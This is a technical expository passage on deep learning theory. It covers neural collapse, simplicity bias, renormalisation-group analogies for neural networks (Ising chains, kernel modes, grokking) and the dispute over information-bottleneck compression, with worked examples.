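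### Two regularities at the end of training

Networks can also end up with few dimensions after long training. Simon and colleagues describe a pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues discovered in 2020. Late in the training of a classifier with $C$ classes, the representations in the last hidden layer cluster tightly around the average for their class. The class averages form a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle, so every pair is equally far apart. Measured from their common centre, the averages have equal lengths and sum to zero, which fixes the angle between any two:

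$$0=\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{C} m_i\Big|^2\propto C+C(C-1)\cos\theta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \cos\theta=-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

For ten classes, the angle between any two class averages is about 96°, and the averages span nine dimensions however wide the layer is. Because the averages form a simplex, they are all equally far apart, so their distances don't reflect that "cat" is more similar to "dog" than to "truck".

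Real networks approach this geometry without reaching it exactly. The explanation that Simon and colleagues cite applies to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, combined with a small penalty on large weights. Greater separation between classes lowers the cross-entropy but raises the penalty, so their sum is lowest when the classes are spread as evenly as possible. A separate argument is needed to show that the earlier layers can produce this arrangement and that training finds it.

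The neural feature ansatz is a rule about the first layer. It relates the layer's weights $W_1$ to how sensitive the trained network's output $f$ is to its input:

$$W_1^\top W_1\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top\big].$$

The matrix on the right is the average gradient outer product. If the output depends only on the first pixel, every gradient points along that pixel's axis, and the rule predicts that all the first-layer weights attach to that pixel. Simon and colleagues call the rule "heuristic and inexact", but it often predicts the leading eigenvectors of $W_1^\top W_1$ very well. Similar rules hold in deeper layers, and theorists have only partly explained why these rules work.

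In a two-layer linear network, a rule like this can give the correct directions without giving their correct proportions. After training from small weights, a mode of strength $u$ has a factor of $\sqrt u$ in each layer, so its eigenvalue on the left, in $W_1^\top W_1$, is $u$. The output's sensitivity to that mode is $u$, so its eigenvalue on the right, after summing over the outputs, is $u^2$. Both sides have the same eigenvectors, but for modes of strength 3 and 1 the eigenvalues are in the ratio 3 to 1 on the left and 9 to 1 on the right.

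### Gradient descent or an inbuilt Occam's razor?

Training might favour simple functions because of how gradient descent updates the parameters, or because most parameter settings encode simple functions. Mingard and colleagues defend the second explanation in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. *Sometimes less is more* summarises their claim as a strong bias towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning functions that a short program can compute. On this view, almost any method of finding parameters that fit the data will probably find a simple function.

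A single neuron shows how random parameters can make simple rules more likely. Suppose it has two inputs, each 1 or $-1$, and outputs yes when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b>0$, with all three parameters drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. It can produce 14 of the 16 possible rules. Six of them don't depend on at least one of the inputs, such as "always yes" or "copy $x_1$", and each has a probability of 10.8%. The other eight depend on both inputs, such as "yes only if both are 1", and each has a probability of 4.4%. Each simpler rule is therefore about 2.5 times as likely as each of the others before any training.

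Supporters of this view test it by sampling parameters at random. Refinetti and colleagues report that Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the large majority of networks with random weights compute Boolean functions with short descriptions. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that functions networks are more likely to learn tend to have lower Lempel-Ziv complexity, meaning their outputs compress better. The most direct test compares trained networks with random networks that fit the same data. According to Belrose and colleagues, such random networks are too rare to find by guessing, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated their behaviour with the Gaussian approximation for wide networks. If the two groups compute the same functions equally often, gradient descent adds little bias of its own toward particular functions.

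Supporters of the dynamical explanation test it by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the training. *SimBa* (2024) describes the original form of this view, in which noise in stochastic gradient descent pushes networks towards flat regions of the loss, where the functions are simpler. The effect of batch noise on staging supports this view. But noise can't be the whole explanation, since Rahaman and colleagues saw low frequencies come first even when they used the full dataset at every step. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same order with quasi-Newton methods, which also use estimates of the loss's curvature. Changing the initial weights is a less clean test than it looks, because it also changes the distribution that the rival explanation samples from.

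Architecture clearly affects which functions a network favours. *Sometimes less is more* describes networks whose designers chose neuron responses that bias them towards complex functions. Rahaman and colleagues also found evidence for the parameter-counting view in a paper mainly about the speed of training. When they nudged a trained network's weights in random directions, the high-frequency parts of its function deteriorated first, which suggests that few parameter settings can express them.

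Counting parameters plausibly explains why the final function is simple, but it doesn't predict the order in which a network learns. In the two-layer linear network, the final function is the same for every $u_0$ in the table above, and only the dynamics explain why a smaller $u_0$ separates the stages. Researchers also haven't settled how far simplicity explains good performance on new data. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) say that applying Occam's razor to such large models is debated, although their measure of description length closely tracks the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10.

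### When the simple cue is the wrong one

A bias toward simple features can keep a network from using better ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues built datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. In the synthetic data, the simple feature separated the classes with one threshold on one coordinate, while the complex ones needed several thresholds. Another dataset combined handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. After training, they scrambled either the simple feature or the complex ones across the test examples and measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

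Scrambling the complex features left the AUC at 1.00, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to about 0.5, the same as guessing. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for different optimisers and initial weights. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* notes that the networks still relied on the simple feature when it had the smaller margin. A smaller disturbance can flip the answer when the margin is smaller, so in that case the networks relied on the less robust feature.

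A variant of the two-layer model shows why longer training may not help. Suppose two cues both equal the label, but one is twice as large in the input, and each reaches the output through its own hidden neuron. With cue sizes $c_1=1$ and $c_2=\tfrac12$, the path strengths obey

$$\tau\frac{du_i}{dt}=2c_iu_i\,(1-c_1u_1-c_2u_2).$$

Both cues share the same error, the bracket on the right. Once the larger cue has removed that error, the smaller one stops growing. If both start at 0.001, the larger cue ends up supplying 98% of the output, compared with 80% in a one-layer network. The weak modes in the earlier example eventually rose because each had its own error.

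Later work has found other cases where this bias is harmful. *Sometimes less is more* cites evidence that the bias can stop a linear model from using the label even when the label is one of the inputs. It also describes 2026 experiments in which transformers' extreme simplicity bias made it possible to construct noisy datasets that they failed to learn from.

More data can sometimes lead a network to replace a shortcut with a more complex rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as choosing the shortest description of the data, counting the bits needed to specify a rule and to correct its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut for a yes-or-no label is right 90% of the time and a complex rule 99%. The complex rule needs about 0.39 fewer bits of correction per example, so if it takes 1,000 more bits to specify, it gives the shorter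 total description after about 2,600 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. But if the shortcut is right on every training example, as in Shah and colleagues' data, it needs no corrections, so more examples of the same kind will never favor the complex rule.

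## Does renormalisation explain which details matter?

Networks learn coarse patterns before fine ones, and theories based on averages ignore individual neurons. Leaving out details is safe only if they hardly affect what remains. Physicists check this with a method called the renormalisation group (RG). They repeat one coarse-graining step many times, rescale the system after each step, and track which parameters grow and which shrink.

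### A chain of magnets

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of tiny magnets, or spins, that each point up ($s_i=1$) or down ($s_i=-1$). The probability of an arrangement is proportional to $\exp(K\sum_i s_is_{i+1})$, so a positive coupling $K$ favours neighbours that agree. To coarse-grain the chain, add up the probabilities over both values of every second spin. A spin with neighbours $a$ and $c$ contributes

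$$\sum_{s=\pm1}e^{Ks(a+c)}=2\cosh\big(K(a+c)\big),$$

which is $2\cosh 2K$ if $a$ and $c$ agree and 2 if they don't. A direct coupling $K'$ between $a$ and $c$ would favour agreement by a factor of $e^{2K'}$. Setting this equal to $\cosh 2K$ and rearranging gives

$$\tanh K'=(\tanh K)^2.$$

The surviving spins therefore form another Ising chain, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. If the coupling starts at $K=1$, successive steps reduce it to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. In a long chain, $\tanh K$ is the correlation between neighbours, and correlations multiply along the chain, so spins two places apart have a correlation of $(\tanh K)^2$. The shorter chain gives exactly the right probabilities for the surviving spins, but it doesn't describe the removed spins.

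A fixed point is a set of parameters that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has one at $K=0$, where the spins are independent, and one at infinite $K$, where they all agree. Repeating the step shrinks any coupling in between towards zero, so every such chain looks like a row of independent spins from far enough away.

Sums of random numbers show what happens to other details. Take many independent numbers from the same distribution, add them in pairs, and divide each sum by $\sqrt2$. The variance stays the same, and other properties of the distribution change by a fixed factor:

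| Property | Factor per step | Factor after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | 32 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Skewness (lopsidedness) | 0.71 | 0.031 |
| Excess kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The fixed point is a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. A perturbation that grows under repeated coarse-graining, such as a small mean, is called relevant, and one that shrinks, such as skewness, is called irrelevant. Many different distributions converge to the same Gaussian, an example of what physicists call universality. The Gaussian outputs of very wide random networks are one case.

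The two-dimensional Ising model has a fixed point at its critical temperature, where patches of aligned spins exist at every size. Near this point, the temperature and any external magnetic field are relevant, while the exact pattern of short-range couplings is mostly irrelevant. This insensitivity to microscopic detail is called universality. In three dimensions, it explains why certain magnets and boiling fluids obey the same power laws near their critical points, although their molecules have little in common.

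Machta and colleagues connected RG to sloppiness in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*. One of their models is a particle that hops along a line, with a separate probability for each length of hop. All these probabilities can be measured about equally well by an observer who sees single hops, but one who sees only where particles are after many hops can measure little more than their average drift and how fast they spread, because skewness and other details of the hops fade as in the table. The eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix therefore separate, leaving a few stiff combinations of parameters. In the two-dimensional Ising model, coarse-graining similarly preserved information about the relevant combinations while removing it for the irrelevant ones. This explains how a few parameters can control predictions in physics. Extending the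 explanation to networks requires a counterpart to distance or time.

### Do layers act as RG steps?

One candidate is depth. Successive layers of an image classifier respond to larger and more abstract features, much as repeated coarse-graining brings out larger patterns. *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) proposed that the two processes correspond exactly for one type of network.

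A restricted Boltzmann machine models the probabilities of binary data. Its visible units $v$ hold the data, and they connect only to a second layer of hidden units $h$, which have no connections among themselves. The probability of a joint state is proportional to $e^{-E(v,h)}$, where the energy $E$ depends on the weights. To build a deep network, researchers train one machine, use the values of its hidden units as data for the next, and repeat.

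In the 1970s, the physicist Leo Kadanoff and colleagues developed an approximate form of RG that also uses hidden spins. If the visible spins have energy $H(v)$, a function $T(v,h)$ ties the hidden spins to them, and summing over the visible spins gives the hidden ones an energy of their own:

$$e^{-H'(h)}=\sum_v e^{T(v,h)-H(v)}.$$

Mehta and Schwab set $T=H-E$. The right-hand side becomes $\sum_v e^{-E(v,h)}$, which is proportional to the Boltzmann machine's probability for $h$. Kadanoff's coarse-grained energy is therefore also the energy that describes the machine's hidden layer.

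The algebra is correct, but it holds for any weights, including those of an untrained machine, so the argument depends on which $T$ training produces. Kadanoff's condition for an exact step is that $\sum_h e^{T(v,h)}=1$ for every $v$, and Mehta and Schwab show that a machine meets it when it reproduces the data distribution perfectly. This condition only makes $e^T$ a proper conditional probability of $h$ given $v$, so hidden spins set by coin flips would also satisfy it. The hidden units of a restricted Boltzmann machine can't be coin flips, because they have to account for all the correlations between visible units, but the condition doesn't require them to represent large-scale patterns.

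Mehta and Schwab therefore also trained a stack of machines with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples from a 40 by 40 Ising model slightly above its critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of spins, and the patches grew from layer to layer, although the architecture didn't specify which spins were neighbours. The 25 units at the top were enough to reconstruct the rough outline of a sample. Training included a penalty that pushes weights to zero, which favours compact patches when nearby spins are the most correlated. A stricter test would check whether the couplings between hidden units change from layer to layer as RG predicts.

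Lin and colleagues object that RG has little to do with finding patterns in unlabelled data. Physicists decide in advance that they want large-scale properties, so RG is closer to supervised learning, with those properties as the labels. Their own example shows why this matters. Suppose the brightness $\phi$ of an image follows a distribution with surprisal

$$\int\sum_{i\ge0}y_i\,\big(\nabla^i\phi\big)^2\,d^2r,$$

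where $\nabla^i$ means differentiating $i$ times across the image. Averaging blocks of $b\times b$ pixels and rescaling multiplies each parameter $y_i$ by $b^{2-2i}$. With 2 by 2 blocks, $y_0$ quadruples at each step, $y_1$ stays the same and $y_2$ falls to a quarter, so after three steps $y_2$ is 64 times smaller. If two classes of image differ in $y_0$ or $y_1$, a network can tell them apart from heavily coarsened images. If they differ only in $y_2$, which affects fine texture, coarsening erases the difference. A network that has to distinguish silk from linen may depend on exactly the details that RG calls irrelevant.

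An early version of Lin and colleagues' paper also claimed a counterexample to the mapping. Schwab and Mehta replied in 2016 that the counterexample rested on a misunderstanding of Kadanoff's procedure and was compatible with their result. Even if they are right about the algebra, that alone does not answer the broader objection. Lin and colleagues accept that a generalised RG might replace the change of scale with some other transformation, and say the test is whether ideas such as fixed points give concrete insight into learning algorithms.

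Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, add that the same formal analogy holds for any hierarchical probability model. The analogy doesn't explain learning, because training keeps changing the couplings, whereas in RG the requirement to preserve the total probability weight fixes them. They also compared RG and neural networks numerically using relative entropy, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In Ising models, they measured how far the distribution moved from the original as they removed spins. In random networks, they measured how far it moved from that of the input layer with depth. In both cases, the relative entropy rose steadily and levelled off.

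This similarity is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Both systems have a phase transition, the kind of feature RG explains well, but relative entropy showed no sign of it in either. Erdmenger and colleagues conclude that they need more refined measures.

### Random networks and broad data

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin use the analogy in a more limited and more quantitative way in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. They follow how the distribution of a network's signals changes from layer to layer when the weights are random, and call this "representation group flow". The calculation is short for a common type of neuron that passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. If a neuron's input is Gaussian with variance $V$, its squared output averages $V/2$. If the weights into each neuron of the next layer have a total variance of $C$, the signal's variance there is $CV/2$.

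The flow therefore keeps the variance fixed only at $C=2$. After 50 layers, the variance is about 0.5% of its original value with $C=1.8$ and more than 100 times its original value with $C=2.2$. The scale of the initial weights is relevant in the RG sense, so engineers have to tune it. The shape of the weight distribution matters much less, since each neuron adds up many weighted inputs.

Width is another relevant detail. For these neurons, the relative variance of the squared output is 5, so the average over a layer of $n$ neurons has a relative variance of $5/n$. The errors compound across layers, and after $L$ layers the relative variance is about $5L/n$. For 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, this is 0.25, so the signal's strength typically differs from the infinite-width prediction by about half. Departures from Gaussian behaviour thus grow with depth, and the ratio $L/n$ controls their size.

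Here RG does identify which details of the random weights matter. But the same calculation can't show whether a trained network's layers discard fine features of an image, because training changes the weights to suit the task.

In *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) argue that depth corresponds only to the first half of an RG step, the coarse-graining. The step then rescales, and they propose that the counterpart of rescaling is training on a broader range of data. If a network that can represent only a fixed number of features also learns about animals from a second continent, it has to use some features for the new distinctions and give up finer ones.

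They represent a deep layer by $n$ yes-or-no features, ordered from coarse to fine, and define one step as follows:

1. Add a new coarsest feature that is on half of the time and independent of the others.
2. With probability $\alpha$, switch all the features off. Choose $\alpha$ to keep the entropy of the representation, its average number of bits, constant.
3. Drop the finest feature.

Repeating this leads to a unique fixed point, which is easy to find when $n$ is large. If the last reset was $m$ steps ago, the $m$ coarsest features are random and the rest are off. The probability of a state therefore depends only on its finest active feature, and the distribution contains no other information about the data. Each extra level of detail multiplies the probability by $(1-\alpha)/2$, so with $\alpha=0.2$, a state whose finest active feature is the sixth is 0.4 times as likely as one whose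 finest is the fifth.

Orientale Caputo and colleagues report that deep belief networks (stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines) and autoencoders (networks that compress data and reconstruct it) came closer to this distribution as the data became broader and the layers deeper. This supports the prediction, but the fixed point follows from assuming that each broader domain adds a balanced feature unrelated to the existing ones, which real data may not satisfy. The distribution also describes only how often each code occurs. Two networks could share it and still use the same codes for different things, because a code's meaning depends on the weights that connect it to the data.

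### Kernel modes as scales

RG can also describe learning if patterns in the data take the place of layers. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) uses the eigenmodes of a network's kernel as scales. Modes with large eigenvalues correspond to large-scale patterns, and those with small eigenvalues correspond to fine details. The paper's claims are about the functions a network learns and its loss.

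They begin with an infinitely wide network in the lazy limit, trained by noisy gradient descent with a penalty on large weights until its statistics settle. Its output contains mode $k$ with strength $f_k$, and the target contains it with strength $y_k$. The network's initial preferences pull $f_k$ towards zero, more strongly if the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is small. The $P$ training examples pull it towards $y_k$, less strongly if the noise $\kappa$ is large. The most likely value minimises

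$$\frac{f_k^2}{2\lambda_k}+\frac{P}{2\kappa}(f_k-y_k)^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa/P}\,y_k.$$

The network learns a mode well if $\lambda_k$ is much larger than $\kappa/P$, and hardly at all if it is much smaller. For many datasets and kernels, the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law, $\lambda_k=k^{-1-\alpha}$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the reset probability above.) The network half-learns the mode where the two quantities are equal:

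$$k_P=\left(\frac{P}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\kappa=1$ and 10,000 examples, the cut-off is at mode 100:

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Fraction learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.000025 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1% |

Four times as many examples would double the cut-off. The formula also gives a learning curve. If the target's squared strengths $y_k^2$ fall as $k^{-1-\beta}$, the error of the average prediction comes mainly from modes near and beyond the cut-off. Their errors add up to roughly $k_P^{-\beta}$, which is proportional to $P^{-\beta/(1+\alpha)}$.

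None of this needs RG, because the modes don't affect one another and it is safe to ignore any of them. RG becomes useful when they interact. Finite width or a different loss function can make them do so, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent such effects by an additional cost proportional to

$$U\Big[\sum_k(f_k-y_k)^2\Big]^2.$$

Multiplying out the square produces terms such as the squared error in mode 10 times the squared error in mode 5,000. Replacing the squared error in mode 5,000 with its average leaves an extra penalty on errors in mode 10, which has the same effect as increasing $P/\kappa$. The fine modes therefore influence the coarse ones mostly by changing this one number. The averaging also changes $U$ slightly and produces a more complicated interaction, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues neglect.

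### What happens with more data

An RG step in this model removes the finest modes and relabels the rest to fill the original range. If $\alpha=1$ and the step halves the number of modes, the relabelling alone makes $P/\kappa$ four times as large, so the amount of data is relevant. The growth of an interaction is described by two exponents, rather than the one physicists would normally expect, because average errors vary smoothly from one mode to the next while random fluctuations in different modes are independent, and the two contributions rescale differently.

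Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore give each interaction a "scaling interval" that contains all its possible exponents. In the simplest case, where $\beta=\alpha+1$, the interval for $U$ runs from $2\beta-1$ to $2\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ this is 3 to 4, so halving the number of modes multiplies the interaction's effects by between 8 and 16. An interaction is relevant if its whole interval is positive and irrelevant if its whole interval is negative. If the interval contains zero, the exponents alone don't determine whether the interaction is relevant.

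So the interaction matters more at coarse scales, but the data limit how far it can grow. The flow starts at the finest modes and stops at the cut-off $k_P$, below which the examples largely determine the output. Suppose there are 10,000 modes. With 10,000 examples, the flow stops at mode 100, after the number of modes has shrunk by a factor of 100. With a million examples, it stops at mode 1,000, after the number has shrunk by a factor of only 10, so the interaction has much less room to grow.

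With enough data, the learning curve therefore approaches that of the network without interactions, which is the model's Gaussian fixed point. This implies a form of universality, because the differences in behaviour between two networks with different $U$ shrink as the dataset grows. The approach can be slow. In the example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, the error of the average prediction falls as $1/P$, and the relative size of the corrections falls as $1/P$ for one part and $1/\sqrt P$ for the other, so a hundred times as much data reduces the slower part only tenfold. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the corrections can be significant at any realistic amount of data.

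In simulations of the model with a weak interaction, RG predicted the errors in individual modes better than either the Gaussian theory or a standard first-order correction to it. The remaining discrepancies were mostly near the cut-off, where modes are only partly learned. With the same settings, a model trained on 500 examples had larger errors than one trained on 1,000. Adjusting its noise and interaction strength according to the RG equations made the errors in the shared modes match.

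These tests cover only the mathematical model, and its predictions have not yet been compared with the scaling of real networks. The theory covers only weakly nonlinear networks with strong regularisation, where noise and the weight penalty keep the network from fitting its examples too closely. It averages over possible training sets in a way that makes training error and test error equal, so it can't describe overfitting.

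It also isn't clear that real networks approach this fixed point as their training data grow. In the theory of Seroussi and colleagues, more data strengthen feature learning unless the training error falls at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of training examples. A network of fixed width could therefore move away from the weakly nonlinear regime as n grows.

### Renormalised regression

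A separate line of work deals with the differences between training sets. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and Renormalization in High-Dimensional Regression*, bring together results on ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The formula for $f_k$ above describes ridge regression with a penalty of $\delta=\kappa/P$, provided that the examples represent every mode accurately. A finite sample doesn't. The sampling errors in all the modes together act like a larger penalty $\tilde\delta$, which solves

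$$\tilde\delta=\delta+\frac{\tilde\delta}{P}\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\tilde\delta}.$$

The sum counts how many modes the model learns, with partly learned modes counting as fractions. In the earlier example, the sum is about 157, small compared with 10,000 examples, so the penalty rises by less than 2% and the simple formula is accurate.

The correction is necessary because, with no penalty ($\delta=0$), the simple formula predicts that the model learns every mode perfectly, however many there are, which is impossible from 10,000 examples. The equation above instead requires the sum to equal $P$. For $\lambda_k=1/k^2$, the sum is close to $\pi/(2\sqrt{\tilde\delta})$, so the modes that the model can't learn act as an effective penalty of about $2.5\times10^{-8}$ on all the others, and the cut-off is near mode 6,400.

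Test error needs one more correction. When the labels contain no noise, it equals the squared error of the unlearned parts of the target divided by $1-\gamma$, where

$$\gamma=\frac1P\sum_k\left(\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\tilde\delta}\right)^2.$$

In this example, $\gamma$ is about one half without an explicit penalty, so variation between training sets doubles the test error even though the training error is zero.

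"Renormalisation" has a narrower meaning here. Atanasov and colleagues use the mathematics of large random matrices to absorb the effect of many unobserved details into one adjusted parameter, the effective penalty. They do not repeat a coarse-graining step or classify perturbations as relevant or irrelevant. Within ridge regression, though, the effective penalty is about as good an example of a macro-variable as the field has. It summarises the influence of every unlearned mode on the learned ones, and the formulas need no fitted constants and become accurate for large datasets. Like the linear theory of training discussed earlier, they assume a fixed kernel.

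### Grokking as a critical point

RG is best known for explaining sudden transitions, which also occur in neural networks. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later, often abruptly. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a form of RG to a network's neurons during this transition.

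The task was addition modulo 97, which works like adding hours on a 97-hour clock. The network had 500 hidden neurons and trained on half of all possible pairs of numbers. In 30 runs with different starting weights and training examples, accuracy on new pairs rose fastest at about pass 145 through the training data. It reached 99% between passes 170 and 182.

Neurons have no positions, so Chen and colleagues had to arrange them on a line before coarse-graining them. They defined the coupling between two neurons as the second derivative of the loss with respect to the squared sizes of their weight vectors. This coupling is large when the neurons respond to the same inputs and affect the same outputs. They then used an eigenvector calculation to order the neurons so that strongly coupled ones tended to be close together. Each renormalisation step merged adjacent pairs, so the first step turned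 500 neurons into 250 blocks.

Chen and colleagues summarised the couplings by two numbers, the average strength between neighbours on the line ($K_1$) and between neurons two places apart ($K_2$), and measured both before and after merging. They did this for 65 combinations of training time and weight decay, the penalty on large weights. A linear map fitted to these points has eigenvalues of 1.57 and $-1.62$. In a physical system, two such eigenvalues determine a whole set of critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities change near a transition. They derived five exponents, which differed from direct fits to their training runs by between 1.2% and 9.7%.

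One of the comparisons used separate experiments to test the theory's prediction of how the transition sharpens as the modulus increases. Direct measurements on seven moduli gave an exponent of 1.40, against a predicted 1.44. When rescaled with the predicted exponent, the accuracy curves for all seven moduli nearly coincided.

There are reasons to be cautious. Ordinary RG on a lattice works because distant parts of the system hardly affect each other directly, but here the closest neurons on the line have only about twice the coupling of the most distant ones. Each neuron has at most four others within two places and at least 495 further away, so $K_1$ and $K_2$ probably capture a small part of the total interaction. Chen and colleagues also attribute the negative eigenvalue to the reduction to two couplings, not to a physical effect.

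The classification into relevant and irrelevant also depends on the choice of units. Chen and colleagues describe a block by the average of its two neurons' squared sizes. If they had used the sum, every coupling between blocks would be four times smaller, and the eigenvalues would be about 0.39 and $-0.40$, so both directions would shrink instead of growing. Physicists usually settle this by choosing the rescaling that produces a fixed point. The match with the direct fits gives some support to using averages, but the five exponents are not independent evidence because they all derive from two eigenvalues.

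Even if the exponents are right, the calculation doesn't identify any irrelevant details. With the chosen units, both of its directions are relevant, and Chen and colleagues discarded all the other properties of the coupling matrix before fitting the map. To show that those properties are irrelevant, they would have to include more couplings and find eigenvalues smaller than one. The experiment also covers only one small architecture and one task.

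### Scale-aware interpretability

Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they simplify a network to explain it. They may describe a computation in terms of a few features and treat the remaining activity as noise, but that activity could affect the output in unusual cases. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* proposes using renormalisation to follow how fine features combine into coarse ones and to bound how much the discarded detail can affect the output.

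Such a bound would need to limit how much later layers amplify an error. Suppose an explanation leaves out a small part of a layer's activity, and each later layer multiplies the resulting error by at most 0.8. After 20 layers the error is at most about 1% of its original size, so it is safe to ignore. If the factor is 1.1, the error can grow almost sevenfold. The bound has to hold for every input of interest, but most of the results above describe averages over random weights, noise or training sets. A detail can be irrelevant on average and still change the answer on a particular input. For example, a small change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it.

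The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet derived a useful bound of this kind for a large language model. Doing so would require a definition of scale that suits the model's features. The kernel modes of Peraza Coppola and colleagues provide one for nearly lazy networks, but in rich training the kernel and its modes change as the network learns. Researchers would also have to show that the fine features a method discards stay unimportant on inputs that differ from those used to identify them.

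## Do networks discard the information they do not need?

Physicists who use renormalisation decide in advance that large-scale properties matter. That is the wrong choice for a network that has to tell silk from linen, which differ in their fine texture. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, instead treats details as relevant if they help with the prediction task. It later became a theory of deep learning, according to which the hidden layers increasingly keep the information about the input that helps predict the label and lose the rest as training proceeds.

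### The bottleneck and a worked example

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the target and $T$ a representation computed from $X$, possibly with some added randomness. The information bottleneck chooses $T$ to minimise

$$I(X;T)-\beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term counts the bits that $T$ keeps about the input, and the second rewards the bits it keeps about the target. One bit about the target offsets $\beta$ bits about the input. The first section's criterion for a macro-variable did not penalize detail, so the full microscopic description always satisfied it.

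Suppose $X$ is three fair coin flips, written as bits, $Y$ is the first bit and $\beta=2$:

| What $T$ keeps | $I(X;T)$ | $I(T;Y)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second bit | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| All three bits | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| First bit, flipped 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.53 |

Keeping only the first bit is the best choice. $T$ gets all its information about $Y$ from $X$, so $I(X;T)$ is at least $I(T;Y)$, and the score can't go below −1. If $\beta$ were less than 1, the best choice would be to keep nothing.

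When $\beta$ is very large, the best $T$ is the coarsest quantity that predicts $Y$ as well as the whole input does. Statisticians call this a minimal sufficient statistic, and *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement* (2017) describes the bottleneck as a generalisation of it. Shalizi and Moore's groups of histories follow the same idea, with future measurements as the target. (Minimal latents, in the next section, are also related.)

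For small problems, an algorithm can search for $T$ directly. Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, give the original update rule as

$$p(t\mid x)\;\propto\;p(t)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\,D\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid t)\big)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. Each input moves towards the value of $T$ whose prediction for $Y$ is closest to its own. In the example, the four inputs that start with 1 make the same prediction, so the rule treats them alike. The algorithm can still get stuck at a poor solution, and it needs the exact joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, which nobody has for photographs or text.

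### The dispute over compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, proposed that ordinary training does something similar. They trained a small network to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. Its seven fully connected hidden layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. If the patterns are equally likely, the input contains 12 bits of information, and the label contains at most one. They plotted $I(X;T)$ against $I(T;Y)$ for every layer during training. Both rose during a short fitting phase, then $I(X;T)$ fell during a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression explains why deep networks do well on new data.

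Most of the neurons used the tanh response, which levels off at −1 and 1. In 2018, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues compared it with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and was the response used in the previous section's random networks. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), the tanh networks compressed in every layer, while the ReLU networks did not compress but still generalised well. So compression, at least as these experiments measured it, isn't necessary for generalisation.

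Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated the mutual information badly. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) used another estimator and again found both phases. But a better estimator can't settle the dispute if the network is deterministic, because the exact mutual information hardly ever changes.

In a deterministic network, the input fixes the activations. With 4,096 equally likely input patterns, $I(X;T)$ is exactly 12 bits as long as no two patterns produce identical activations, even if the activations differ only in the tenth decimal place. Rounding aside, training a tanh network changes the activations but almost never makes them identical for two patterns. With continuous inputs, $I(X;T)$ is usually infinite. If a neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1 that equals its input, reading the output to three decimal places gives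 about 10 bits about the input, six places give about 20, and further places add more bits without limit.

To get a finite number that changes, researchers add noise or sort each neuron's output into bins. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the original plots show the information between the input and the *binned* activations. The width of the bins, or the amount of noise, then strongly affects the result. A single neuron shows how. Suppose its input is spread evenly between −1 and 1, its incoming weight grows from 1 to 100 during training, and the bins are 1/15 wide:

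| Response | Measured bits, weight 1 | Measured bits, weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| ReLU | 2.8 | 6.3 |

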